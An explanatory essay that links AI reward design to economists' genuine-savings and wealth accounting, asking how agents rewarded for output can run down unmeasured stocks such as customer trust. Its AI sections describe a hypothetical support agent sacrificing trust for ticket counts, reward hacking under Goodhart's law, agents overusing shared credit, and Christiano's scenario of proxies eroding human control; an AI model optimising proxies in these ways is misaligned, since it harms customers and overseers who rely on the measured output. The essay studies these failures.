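# Reward signals that count output but miss the depletion of hidden stocks

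## Output, stocks and what a reward can see

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards whatever brings higher rewards. Engineers often tie the reward to output, such as support tickets closed or products sold. This output can go up while something the reward doesn't measure runs down, such as customers' trust or the quality of a body of data that many people share. Economists found the same fault in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output in a year, which adds the timber from a felled forest but subtracts nothing for the loss of the forest.

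### Flows, stocks and proxies

A flow is a quantity that one counts over a period, such as sales per day. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and can build up or run down, such as trust or the fish in a lake. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rulebook for national accounts, ties them together by requiring that flows explain every change in a stock between one date and the next:

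closing stock = opening stock + additions − losses

The losses include those that nobody agreed to, such as damage from a natural disaster. If a firm keeps both kinds of account and raises this month's income by emptying its warehouse, its balance sheet will show the smaller inventory. An agent's reward is usually a flow, with no balance sheet to record changes in stocks. A hidden stock is one that matters to people but is not counted in the agent's reward.

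A reward that counts output is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: schools care about education but measure test scores, and governments care about welfare but measure GDP. Neth grants that proxies are useful, because the real goal is often too complicated to measure and people still have to make decisions. Some proxies only correlate with the goal, while others, such as a ticket count, measure part of what matters and omit the rest.

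### A support agent and its customers' trust

Rewards of this sort are realistic. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, describes a setting where the agent earns reward only when a customer conversation leads to an outcome such as a resolved issue or a purchase.

Suppose a hypothetical support agent can work carefully or hastily. When it works carefully, it closes 10 tickets a day and customers' trust stays the same. When it works hastily, it closes 14, but its curt answers lower trust by 2 points a day on whatever scale the company uses. If the reward is the number of tickets closed, the agent earns 14 a day for hasty work and 10 for careful work. After 20 working days, the hasty agent has closed 80 more tickets than the careful one would have, and trust is 40 points lower.

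Comparing the two ways of working requires a value for a point of trust, measured in tickets. If a point is worth 3 tickets, a day of haste yields 14 − (2 × 3) = 8, which is less than 10, so haste is the worse choice. If a point is worth *p* tickets, haste yields 14 − 2*p*, so the two ways break even when *p* is 2. The company only needs to know whether a point is worth more or less than 2 tickets, which is much easier to find out than its exact value.

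Economists call such a figure a shadow price, meaning the value of one more unit of a stock, whether or not it is traded. Coyle and Wdowin (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Capitals*, distinguish it from exchange value, the price at which a buyer and a seller would trade. A tree may have commercial value as timber, but it also stores carbon and cools the street. The shadow price includes these benefits, while the exchange value leaves them out because they go to people who take no part in a sale. Coyle and Wdowin warn that some economists use "shadow price" for an estimated market price, a narrower concept. A shadow price also depends on how much of the stock is left. Three tickets might be the right price for a company that customers mostly trust but far too low for one they are about to abandon.

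### Discounting and the horizon

Most losses of trust do their damage later, so the weight an agent gives to later rewards matters. An agent in reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor below 1 once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and with 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, calls an agent with a discount factor of zero "myopic" because it maximises only the next reward.

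The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still carry weight. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 divided by (1 − the discount factor). *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99, which means a horizon of about 100 steps.

### Three ways a stock stays hidden

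The simplest reason a reward misses a stock is that nobody measures it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, included a small example of this in a simulated food wholesaler. When a shopper finds an empty shelf and leaves, nothing is entered in the sales log, so an agent that reads only the log will underestimate both the demand and the harm. Customers' trust often goes unmeasured too, and a company that never asks about it has no figure to put in the reward even if it wants to.

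Measuring a stock does not help when the loss falls on someone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several AI agents that share one limited credit for a software service. The credit is visible, but each agent still does best on its own task by using the service freely. Together they exhaust the credit long before it resets, which stalls every task, including those of the agents that used little. Economists call such a loss an externality, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the idea to human expertise in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, people build expertise by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs saves money now, but the whole economy later has fewer people who can check what machines produce. The argument is theoretical, but it shows how a firm can keep careful accounts of its own and still run down a stock that belongs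 to nobody in particular.

A loss can also come after the agent's horizon. One cause is a low discount factor. Another is that training usually divides the agent's experience into separate episodes, and in Sutton and Barto's account each new episode starts independently of how the last one ended. Raising the discount factor does not fix this. If an episode is one conversation, the support agent always meets a customer whose trust is intact, however badly the last conversation went. Chatbots are an extreme case. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that virtually all implementations set the discount factor to 1.0, which means future rewards are not discounted. But the reward scores one whole response and the episode ends there, so it excludes whatever happens to the user over the following month.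 The same book predicts that discounting will matter again as models take on tasks with many real steps.

Trust in the support example could be hidden in all of these ways at once. The distinction matters because each way calls for a different fix: a survey, a penalty for whoever causes the loss, or a longer measurement period.

### When counting output is enough

Rewarding an agent only for output does not always lead it to deplete a stock. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) points out that a chess reward can be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no mention of the queen. A good player protects the queen anyway, because losing it makes winning less likely. An output reward leads an agent to protect a stock when losing the stock lowers later measured output, the drop comes soon enough to count, and the agent can learn the link.

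For the support agent, the discount factor determines whether haste increases the total reward. Suppose each lost point of trust permanently drives away customers who would have brought 0.03 tickets a day. A day of haste gains 4 tickets at once but loses two points of trust, and so 0.06 tickets a day from the next day on. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the future loss adds up to 0.06 × 99, or about 5.9 tickets, so haste is the worse choice even though the reward doesn't measure trust. Each lost point of trust lowers the agent's discounted return by about 3 tickets. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss is only 0.54 tickets, and haste is the better choice. The two choices are equal at an effective horizon of about 68 days.

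The direction of the effect matters just as much. If a curt answer leads the customer to file a second ticket, rushing also raises the later count, so a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

The agent then has to learn the link, and the evidence on this is not very encouraging. Bansal and colleagues had language models run the wholesaler's buying desk for a simulated 90-day quarter and scored them on the change in the value of the business. In many of the quarters, restaurants and caterers who received short deliveries cut their later orders. After three weeks of deliveries that fell 10% short, a customer's volume dropped by two-thirds, well within the scoring period. The models could remedy this by filling the gaps from local suppliers at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. In 21.4% of 323 such quarters, the nine leading models tested connected the falling orders to their own shortfalls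 in writing. In 3.7%, they also extended protection to every customer within three mornings.

Those figures probably understate how well the models did, since some had already protected most customers by then. GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of its customers' product lines by day 14. But Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 runs and didn't act on it in time in any of them. In the clearest success, Gemini 4 Argon had happened to protect two customers early. By day 10 it could compare them with four unprotected customers whose orders had halved, and it protected the rest that morning. A support agent that treats every customer alike can't make that comparison.

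Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model on a narrower reward, for decisions about restocking single items. The model's daily scores rose, but the 90-day value of the business fell.

Van Roy gives a reason for caution about rewarding agents directly for every stock that designers care about. In an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, people compared clips of play, and a reward learned from their choices gave credit for climbing a ladder, which a player must do to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Rewarding a means as if it were an end can produce an agent that accumulates the means without using it. In the ticket example, if later tickets already reflect the full value of trust, a further penalty of 3 tickets a point counts the same loss twice.

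### Goodhart's law, and why this is not cheating

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about proxies. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, gives the usual wording, which comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neth examines a related formal result, a proof that under certain assumptions maximising a proxy drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level.

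Goodhart's law covers two failures that are easy to confuse. In the first, the count is false. An agent might mark tickets as closed without answering them, and anyone who opens a few tickets will find out. In the second, the count is accurate but misses a loss elsewhere. The hasty agent in the example fails in this second way. It answers and closes 14 tickets, and an inspector who checked all 14 would find them in order.

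Writers on AI often use "reward hacking" for both. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, says that reward hacking is fundamentally exploiting something the specification left out, and that it takes no deception or intent to evade a check. By that definition, the hasty agent is hacking its reward. The distinction still matters in practice because the usual defence against cheating is to inspect the output more closely, which will not reveal the missing trust when the output is genuine.

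### An early warning in AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, took up the problem early. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would widen an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over a short time, such as persuading a voter to support a candidate, but not for helping the voter decide whether that candidate would be good for the country. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with reducing crime, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing real control over resources.

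Christiano's scenario unfolds slowly. People adopt proxies that serve them well at first, and for a while they get richer. Christiano expects them to notice problems and patch the measures, until the system grows too complex for people to understand and fix. In the terms above, the stock that runs down is people's ability to steer their society. But many of the essay's details, such as police forces that suppress complaints, are closer to cheating than to depletion.

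In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that the middle stage would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo such damage. The economist Robin Hanson objected that economists have long studied agents whose interests differ from their employers' and do not find losses nearly so large. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* replies that the main losses Christiano describes come later and outside the job the agent was hired to do, and that the literature does not cover such losses. The paper does mention one economic model, similar to the ticket example, in which a worker can raise short-run performance in ways that reduce the employer's future benefit. The employer does not know that this is possible and ends up worse off.

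## Genuine savings: national accounts that subtract what was used up

Economists have spent decades working out what to subtract from GDP for the stocks a country uses up. Their calculation has the same form as the one for the hasty support agent. Both start with output and subtract the units lost from each stock, multiplied by that stock's shadow price. The parallel is only an analogy, since the economists weren't writing about AI.

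### Why selling oil raises output

Suppose a country earns $70 billion a year from farms and factories and $20 billion from oil, which costs nothing to pump, so its GDP is $90 billion. If it pumps twice as fast and the price holds, GDP rises to $110 billion and the country looks 22% richer. All the extra money comes from selling oil the country already owned. The economist Partha Dasgupta, cited in the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), compares GDP to a football team that counts the goals it scores and ignores the goals it concedes.

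Statisticians have long published net figures, which subtract the wear on machines and buildings. The obvious correction is to subtract the depletion of oilfields too. Robert Repetto and colleagues made an early attempt, covering Indonesia from 1971 to 1984. *Genuine savings* (Dietz and Neumayer, 2004) reports that gross product grew by 7.1% a year, but by only 4.1% after subtracting the wear on produced assets and the loss of natural ones.

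That correction is useful, but 4.1% is still healthy growth, and it doesn't show whether Indonesia was running down its capital. A country can have a high and rising green income and still consume more than that income. Checking for this requires subtracting consumption from green income to see whether total wealth rose or fell.

### Hartwick's rule

In 1974 Robert Solow asked how a country that depends on an exhaustible resource could keep up its standard of living. His answer was to build up produced capital, such as roads and machines, fast enough to make up for the shrinking resource. This works only if produced capital can replace the resource, an assumption known as weak sustainability.

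John Hartwick turned this into a rule in 1977. He showed that a country can hold consumption constant over time if it invests all of its resource rent in produced capital. Resource rent is the revenue from selling a resource minus the cost of extracting it. Under this rule, the country in the example should invest all $20 billion of its oil money, or $40 billion if it pumps twice as fast, and consume only the rest of its income.

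The rule suggests testing whether a country's investment at least matches everything it wears out and uses up. David Pearce and Giles Atkinson applied this test across countries in 1993 by combining published estimates of depletion with ordinary national accounts. Many of the countries saved less than they lost. The next year Kirk Hamilton coined the term "genuine savings", where "genuine" means that the measure covers every form of capital, not just produced capital.

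### The formula, term by term

The standard version comes from 1999, when Hamilton and Clemens, in *Genuine Savings Rates in Developing Countries*, derived it from a model of an economy and calculated it for most of the world:

genuine savings = GNP − C − δK − n(R − g) − σ(e − d) + m

- GNP is gross national product, the income of a country's residents, and C is private and public consumption. GNP minus C is gross savings, the figure that countries normally report.
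- δK is the depreciation of produced capital. Subtracting it gives net savings.
- R is the amount of a resource that the country extracts, g is the amount that grows back (zero for oil), and n is the rent per unit.
- e is the pollution emitted, d is the amount that nature absorbs, and σ is the harm done by one more unit.
- m is current spending on education, such as teachers' salaries. Ordinary accounts treat this as consumption. Hamilton and Clemens add it back as investment in people's skills, or human capital.

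Suppose the country that pumps twice as fast consumes $85 billion, wears out $10 billion of machinery, causes $2 billion of pollution damage and spends $5 billion on teaching. Its gross savings are 110 − 85 = $25 billion, which looks prudent. Its genuine savings, which also subtract the $40 billion of depletion, are 25 − 10 − 40 − 2 + 5 = −$22 billion.

In the model, wealth (W) is the discounted sum of all future wellbeing, with a discount rate *r*. Hamilton and Clemens show that genuine savings, converted into units of wellbeing, equal *r*W minus today's wellbeing. *r*W is a weighted average of wellbeing over the whole future, with the nearest years weighted most. So if genuine savings are negative, people today are better off than that average, and wellbeing must at some point fall below its present level.

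The World Bank took over the calculation and now publishes it as "adjusted net savings". Dietz and Neumayer, in *A critical appraisal of genuine savings as an indicator of sustainability*, give its version in simplified form:

genuine savings = investment in produced capital − net foreign borrowing + net official transfers − depreciation of produced capital − net depletion of natural capital + current education spending

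The first three terms are another way to calculate gross savings. A country that builds a port with borrowed money has a new asset and a new debt, so the Bank subtracts the borrowing. For depletion, the Bank counted four fossil fuels, ten minerals, and wood cut in excess of regrowth. It multiplied each quantity by the price minus the average cost of extraction. For pollution, it at first counted only carbon dioxide, at $20 per tonne of carbon (about $5.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide). It added fine particles in the air in 2003.

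Education is the least precisely measured term. Dasgupta argued that spending overstates the investment because people's skills are lost when they die. Hamilton and Clemens call spending a lower bound on the investment, arguing that the last unit of skill costs more to create than the average one.

### What the figures showed

In 2001 the world's gross savings were 23.9% of its income, and its genuine savings were 12.9%. The Middle East and North Africa had higher gross savings, at 26.9%, but its genuine savings were −5.9%, so by this measure the region was getting poorer.

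Hamilton and Clemens's figures for earlier decades, as a percentage of GNP and with education included, show how far apart the regions were:

| Region | 1970s average | 1980s average | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific | 15.1 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| High-income industrial countries | 15.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| South Asia | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
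| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.3 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −8.9 | −7.7 | −1.8 |

Countries that depended on minerals had the lowest genuine savings. Dietz and Neumayer compared each country's average genuine savings since 1970 with its exports. Savings were negative in every country where fuel and minerals made up more than 60% of exports, except Algeria and Guinea, where they were just above zero. Depletion wasn't always the main cause, though. In parts of Sub-Saharan Africa, machines and buildings were also wearing out faster than people replaced them.

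A country can sell a resource without becoming poorer. Hamilton and Clemens found that Chile's education spending in 1993 and 1994 equalled nearly half the rent from resource depletion and had helped bring genuine savings above zero.

### Why passing the test proves little

Genuine savings for the world as a whole were positive in every year from 1976 to 2000. Positive savings don't show that a country can keep up its standard of living, though persistently negative savings are a sign that it can't.

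Genuine savings can be positive today even if wellbeing later falls below its present level, because they depend on a weighted average of future wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing is 100 today, rises to 120 for the next 50 years and then falls permanently to 50. At a discount rate of 4%, the weighted average is about 110, which is above 100, so genuine savings are positive. An AI agent with a low discount factor similarly gives little weight to late losses.

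The theory also assumes shadow prices that nobody can observe. They come from a model economy in which every resource has an owner, people can trade today for delivery at any future date, and everyone is perfectly informed. Real markets tend to underprice nature. Hamilton and Clemens left fish stocks out, partly because overfishing had pushed the rent close to zero. Accounts based on that rent would deduct almost nothing for the loss of the remaining fish. Observed rents can also make savings look too low. Hamilton and Clemens argue that this happens in a typical economy, where policy encourages too much extraction and rents are higher than they would be under efficient management.

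Prices also change after the accountant has used them. An oil exporter with negative savings may turn out to be sustainable if the oil price rises unexpectedly, and one with positive savings may not be if cheap solar power drives the price down. In principle, every price should be recalculated after each shock. Hamilton thought this impractical and proposed dropping the assumption that prices are efficient. Dietz and Neumayer call the result a paradox, since the method still depends on that assumption. They also cite a proof that, when the discount rate varies over time, negative savings at a single moment need not mean that an economy is unsustainable, so several consecutive years of negative savings are much better evidence than one.

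Then there is population. If wealth grows by 1% a year and the population by 2%, each person has less. The change in wealth per head is

genuine savings per head − (wealth per head × population growth rate)

Correcting for population growth can turn savings from positive to negative in rich countries as well as poor ones. Hamilton calculated that US savings per head in 1997 would have been negative if the population had grown by 1.0% a year instead of 0.8%. Jordan and Niger had positive total savings but negative savings per head.

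The last problem is that the World Bank's early figures left out soil, fish and water, as well as most pollutants. Hamilton and Atkinson put the cost of air pollution in the United Kingdom during the 1980s at 3% to 5% of GDP. Subtracting it would have made British genuine savings negative for most of the early 1980s. Rich countries may have shown positive genuine savings partly because the accounts covered their pollution less fully than the resources that poor countries sell.

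### How much of the oil money is depletion?

By the World Bank's figures, Saudi Arabia's genuine savings were below −20% of its income for most of 25 years. Eric Neumayer pointed out that a country dissaving at that rate would use up most of its capital within decades and collapse. Saudi Arabia hadn't collapsed and still had enormous reserves.

The Bank had been charging the whole rent as depletion. In the example, all $20 billion of oil money counted as lost wealth, whether the country had ten years of oil left or two hundred. Salah El Serafy had proposed a different method, which splits the rent into true income, which the country can safely spend, and a "user cost", which it has to save. The user cost is

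rent × 1 / (1 + *r*)^(*n* + 1)

where *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the number of years that the reserves will last. (This *n* has nothing to do with the rent per unit in Hamilton and Clemens's formula.)

The idea is to turn a temporary income into a permanent one. Suppose the rent is $100 a year, with 20 years of reserves left after this one, and savings earn 4%. The formula sets the user cost at about $44, so the country spends $56 and saves $44 every year. When the oil runs out, the fund has grown to about $1,403 and earns $56 a year, so the country can go on spending the same amount forever. With 80 years of reserves left, the savings have much longer to grow, and the user cost is only about $4.

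Neumayer recalculated the World Bank's figures in 2000 with this method and a discount rate of 4%. The averages for Sub-Saharan Africa and for the Middle East and North Africa were no longer negative, and most individual countries moved from negative to positive. Most of the countries that remained negative would have been negative even without subtracting natural resource depletion, so only a handful were unsustainable because of the resources they extracted.

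The main finding of the early accounts therefore depended heavily on one line of the calculation. El Serafy's method has the advantage of not requiring an efficient economy, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. With 20 years of reserves, raising the discount rate from 4% to 10% cuts the charge from 44% of the rent to about 14%. Estimates of reserves are also much less reliable than production figures. Dietz and Neumayer conclude that the Bank's figures are nonsensical for countries like Saudi Arabia but not normally far off elsewhere, since many reserves would last 20 to 30 years. This seems generous to the Bank, which at 20 years and 4% was charging more than twice what El Serafy would have.

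The two sides were making different forecasts of the rent per barrel. *Non-renewable natural capital and the social cost of carbon in wealth accounting* (Yamaguchi, Agarwala and Atkinson, 2025) puts the rival methods into one framework, in which the effective discount rate is the interest rate minus the growth rate of the rent per barrel. If rents grow as fast as interest, as they would in a simple efficient economy, selling a barrel today deprives the country of a future barrel of equal present value, so the whole rent is depletion. If rents stay flat, the lost barrel is worth far less today because the country would not have sold it for decades.

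There is also a middle course, which charges the average discounted rent over the remaining life of the resource. With flat rents and a 4% discount rate, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Share of rent charged, 20 years left | Share of rent charged, 80 years left | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole current rent | 100% | 100% | The World Bank's early figures and the UN's inclusive wealth reports |
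| Average discounted rent | about 69% | about 30% | The World Bank's current savings figures |
| El Serafy's user cost | about 44% | about 4% | The World Bank's wealth accounts, if one takes the yearly change in the value of the stock |

Anyone deciding how much to penalize an AI agent for using up trust would face a similar choice. A company that expects trust to be as valuable when it runs short as it is today should count nearly the full value of each lost point against the agent now.

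### Counting the stocks themselves

Genuine savings estimate the change in wealth without measuring wealth itself. The alternative is to measure and price each stock, add up the total, and repeat this later. The United Nations Environment Programme has done this since 2012 under the name "inclusive wealth", and the World Bank has published its own wealth accounts since 2006. McGrath, McLaughlin and Hanley (2025), in *Saving or Investing for the Future*, describe how the Bank moved away from genuine savings. In 2021 the Bank said it preferred the change in total wealth per head, and its 2024 report was the first to omit the savings analysis.

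That report found that real wealth per head rose by about 21% between 1995 and 2020, while real GDP per head rose by about 50%. Produced capital per head grew by 47% and human capital by 9%, but renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests and fish, shrank by more than 20% per head. Marine fish stocks fell by more than 45%. In about 15% of countries, GDP per head was growing while wealth per head fell, a pattern these accounts are designed to detect.

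A total can still hide a collapse in one of its parts. Renewable natural capital made up only 6% of measured wealth in 2020, so its decline barely changed the total. The World Bank says 6% is probably an underestimate because it couldn't value everything; water, for example, has no separate entry.

Another gap is that neither the UN programme nor the World Bank explicitly counts social capital. The 2025 rulebook for national accounts, in a passage that McGrath and colleagues quote, lists it among the stocks on which future wellbeing depends, and *GDP in the Future* (Kroese, 2024) gives good governance and civic-mindedness as examples. This gap bears directly on AI systems because, of all the stocks in this literature, social capital is the closest to the customers' trust in the ticket example.

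Direct measurement hasn't ended the disagreements. McGrath and colleagues cite work showing that some countries fail by the UN programme's figures but do well by the World Bank's. They also found that genuine savings estimates are sensitive to the source of the conventional national accounts data. They computed the estimates for 33 countries twice, changing only that source, from the World Bank to the European Commission. The two versions differed by an average of 0.92% of national income, more than double the average deduction for all resource depletion (0.4%). In seven countries, the choice of source changed whether genuine savings were positive or negative in at least one year.

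One likely cause of the disagreement is that statisticians calculate savings by subtracting consumption from income, so errors in two very large numbers end up in a small one. But starting from investment, which they measure more directly, reduced the disagreement only for some countries. McGrath and colleagues advise policymakers to stop treating zero as a pass mark and to look for countries whose savings stay low year after year.

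### Depletion enters the official rulebook

For decades the official accounts left all of this out. The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the rulebook that countries follow, did mention depletion. Singh (2025) explains that it placed depletion under "other changes in the volume of assets", so a country that pumped its oilfield dry would show a smaller stock on its balance sheet but no loss of income.

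The 2025 edition, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March of that year (UN, 2025), treats depletion as a cost of production, like the wear on a machine. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts* explains that this changes net domestic product, net national income and net savings, but not GDP. So a country that doubles its pumping will still report a jump in GDP, and only the net figure will subtract the depletion. The OECD expects statistical offices to publish the growth of both GDP and the net figure.

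The new rule should make little difference to most countries but a larger one to those that depend on extracting natural resources, where faster extraction will raise net growth by less than it does now. Kroese writes that net domestic product is already 10% to 20% below GDP in the average country, and that the gap could exceed 30% in countries that depend on mining.

The old dispute over valuation also continues. For its experimental estimates, the IMF's *Session 2 Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates depletion by the whole net operating surplus of the extractive industry, roughly what is left of its revenue after materials, wages and depreciation. This is close to the World Bank's early method but probably deducts more, since the surplus also includes an ordinary return on the industry's machinery. In March 2026, proposals for the companion rulebook on environmental accounts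 (UN, 2026) postponed recommendations on how to value water depletion and moved the degradation of nature to a separate note.

### Carbon, and who pays for it

Most wealth accounts value oil in the ground at what it will earn, without subtracting the damage from burning it. Yamaguchi and colleagues subtract that damage using the social cost of carbon, which is the total future harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In Europe, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, the charge for using up oil falls to zero when the social cost of carbon is between $50 and $100 a tonne. Recent estimates tend to be much higher. In the Americas, a social cost of $50 a tonne makes the value of the entire oil stock negative.

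If oil is worth less, a country loses less by using it up, so its genuine savings improve even as its total wealth shrinks. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that this isn't a real paradox, because future generations lose less when the asset used up is one they could hardly have used without doing harm. The accounts still need to deduct for the emissions separately, which may cancel some of the improvement.

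The World Bank assigns that charge to the country that emits the carbon. Hamilton and Clemens defended this by assuming that people have a right to a clean environment, so that the Comoros Islands, for instance, have a right not to be flooded because of emissions elsewhere. *Comprehensive National Accounting for Carbon Emissions* (Asheim and Yamaguchi, 2023) argues that if the aim is to learn whether a country can maintain its own standard of living, its accounts should record the damage it will suffer, whoever causes it. The paper's method also includes the expected costs of future emissions and of cutting them. By this measure, developing countries look less sustainable than in the World Bank's figures, because they emit little per person and suffer a great deal from what others emit.

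## Can one stock make up for another? The dispute over substitutability

The genuine savings measure adds up gains and losses across every stock, so a new factory can offset a felled forest in the total. Whether the factory makes up for the forest depends on substitutability, the extent to which more of one stock can make up for less of another. Weak sustainability is the view that a society only has to maintain its total wealth. Strong sustainability is the view that it must also maintain certain stocks regardless of the total.

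### The case for weak sustainability

Solow and Hartwick assumed that produced capital can replace a shrinking natural resource. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, give three conditions, any one of which would justify this assumption: natural resources are so abundant that they never run short, produced capital can replace them even when very little is left, or technology raises the productivity of what remains faster than people use it up.

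The main evidence for substitutability is the record so far. Neumayer (1998) notes in *Preserving natural capital in a world of uncertainty and scarce financial resources* that warnings that resources were about to run out have often proved false. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less and inventors a reason to look for alternatives. European farmers, for instance, produced more food while cropland shrank by a quarter and forests spread by 30%. But between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, food production per head rose by 38% in Asia and fell by 14% in Africa. Neumayer sees this as a problem of distribution within one generation more than a sign that the world is running out of food.

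### The case for strong sustainability

Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, argued that the economy sits inside the world's ecosystem. People lived for most of history with hardly any machines, but they can't live without air and water. Factories also need materials, so building more of them can't eliminate that need.

Paul Ekins and colleagues made the argument more specific by distinguishing four things nature does for people. It supplies raw materials, absorbs waste, provides pleasures such as landscapes, and supports life through breathable air and a stable climate. Dietz and Neumayer think produced capital can replace many raw materials, and perhaps some waste absorption and scenery, but almost certainly not life support.

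A stock is critical if, once it falls below some level, nothing else can make up for the loss. Dietz and Neumayer also count natural capital as critical if losing it would be irreversible, extremely costly or unethical. The ethical argument is that extra consumption is the wrong kind of compensation for a ruined environment, no matter how much future people get to consume.

Ignorance about which actions cause lasting damage strengthens the case for preserving natural stocks. People thought the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer were harmless until the damage was discovered. A society can still fell a forest it preserved unnecessarily, but it can't bring back a species it wrongly let die out.

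Another version of strong sustainability requires only that the total value of natural capital stay constant, so a country could make up for burning coal by building wind farms. Dietz and Neumayer reject this version because it assumes that one part of nature can always replace another. They make the same complaint about the ecological footprint, which converts crops, timber, fish and carbon emissions into hectares of land and adds them together.

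Much of the dispute is about facts. If a stock has no substitute, losing it will eventually reduce production, so even someone who cares only about total wealth has reason to protect it. But the ethical argument for protecting the stock would still apply if a perfect substitute turned up.

### Measuring substitutability

Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. If energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery and firms respond by using 0.5% less energy per machine, σ is 0.5.

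A standard formula shows why σ matters. Suppose output depends equally on two stocks, A and B:

output = (½A^*k* + ½B^*k*)^(1/*k*), where *k* = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of A × B, and as σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller of the two stocks. Both stocks start at 1, so output is 1. Then A doubles to 2 and B halves to 0.5. At σ = 0.5, *k* is −1, so the sum in brackets is ½ × ½ + ½ × 2 = 1.25, and output is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

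The shadow price of B relative to A, (A/B)^(1/σ), is the amount of A needed to make up for losing one more small unit of B. In the first three cases below, it is 1 before the change and 4^(1/σ) after.

| σ | Output after the change | Relative shadow price of B | Level of A that would keep output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 2 | about 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 | no finite amount is enough |
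| 0 (no substitution) | 0.5 | unlimited | no amount is enough |

Weak sustainability is safe in the first two rows, because enough of A can always make up for a loss of B. At σ = 0.5, A can make up for only limited losses of B. If B falls to 0.6, A has to triple to keep output at 1, and once B has halved, no finite amount of A is enough.

The example also shows how accounts can go wrong if they use opening prices. An accountant who values both stocks at their opening price of 1 records a gain of 1 in A and a loss of 0.5 in B, so wealth appears to rise whatever σ is. At the closing price for σ = 0.5, the loss of B is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8 units of A, which makes the net result a loss of 7 units.

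### What the estimates show

Most estimates of substitutability concern energy, because the oil crisis of 1973 made people ask whether industry could replace fuel with better equipment. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018) reviewed this research in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*. The early studies disagreed even on whether firms used more or less machinery when energy prices rose, partly because they used the Allen elasticity, which is unstable when an input makes up a tiny share of costs, as energy does in most industries. Later researchers preferred the Morishima elasticity, which tracks the ratio between two inputs. When Thompson and Taylor recalculated older results this way, they found that machinery and energy were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases.

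But "substitutes" here means only that σ is above zero. Weak sustainability needs a σ of at least 1, and many estimates are lower. For machinery and energy, Dissou and Ghazal found values between 0.13 and 0.69 in the Canadian metal industry from 1961 to 2003. Nguyen and Streitwieser, who compared 10,412 US factories in 1991, found values between 1.25 and 3.78.

Markandya and Galinato (2007), in *How substitutable is natural capital?*, compared whole countries using a nested version of the formula above, which combines some inputs into a group and then combines that group with another input. Cohen and colleagues list the results for 67 countries as 0.48 for energy and 1.14 for land, each measured against produced and human capital together. On these figures, land would pass the test for weak sustainability and energy would fail it.

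Cohen and colleagues don't trust most of these numbers. National figures mix up changes in how firms make things with changes in what a country makes. If expensive energy closes a steelworks and a software firm opens instead, the country uses less energy per unit of output, though nobody has found a way to make steel with less energy. The scale of the study also matters, because a coal-fired power station can hardly run on anything else without huge investment, while an electricity industry can switch to wind. Cohen and colleagues consider Dissou and Ghazal's study the most robust, but it covers only two industries, and some of its elasticities tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s.

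Cohen and colleagues therefore turned to engineering evidence. Industry has cut its energy use per unit of output by about 1% to 1.5% a year, yet its total energy use rose by 79% between 1973 and 2014. They conclude that substitutability in industrial energy and farmland is probably low to moderate. This evidence is indirect, since total energy use also depends on how fast demand for the products grows.

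### Why small changes reveal little about collapse

If A rises by 1% and B falls by 1% in the worked example, output at σ = 2 differs from output at σ = 0.5 by less than 0.01%. The difference becomes obvious only when the stocks change by a large amount.

Economists can use prices to estimate σ from smaller changes, but only if those prices reflect scarcity. Nobody owns the atmosphere or most of the ocean, so firms often use them for free, and economists rarely see how firms would behave if these stocks were scarce and expensive. Even when a stock has a market price, that price may not rise as the stock runs out. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon while its price hardly moved.

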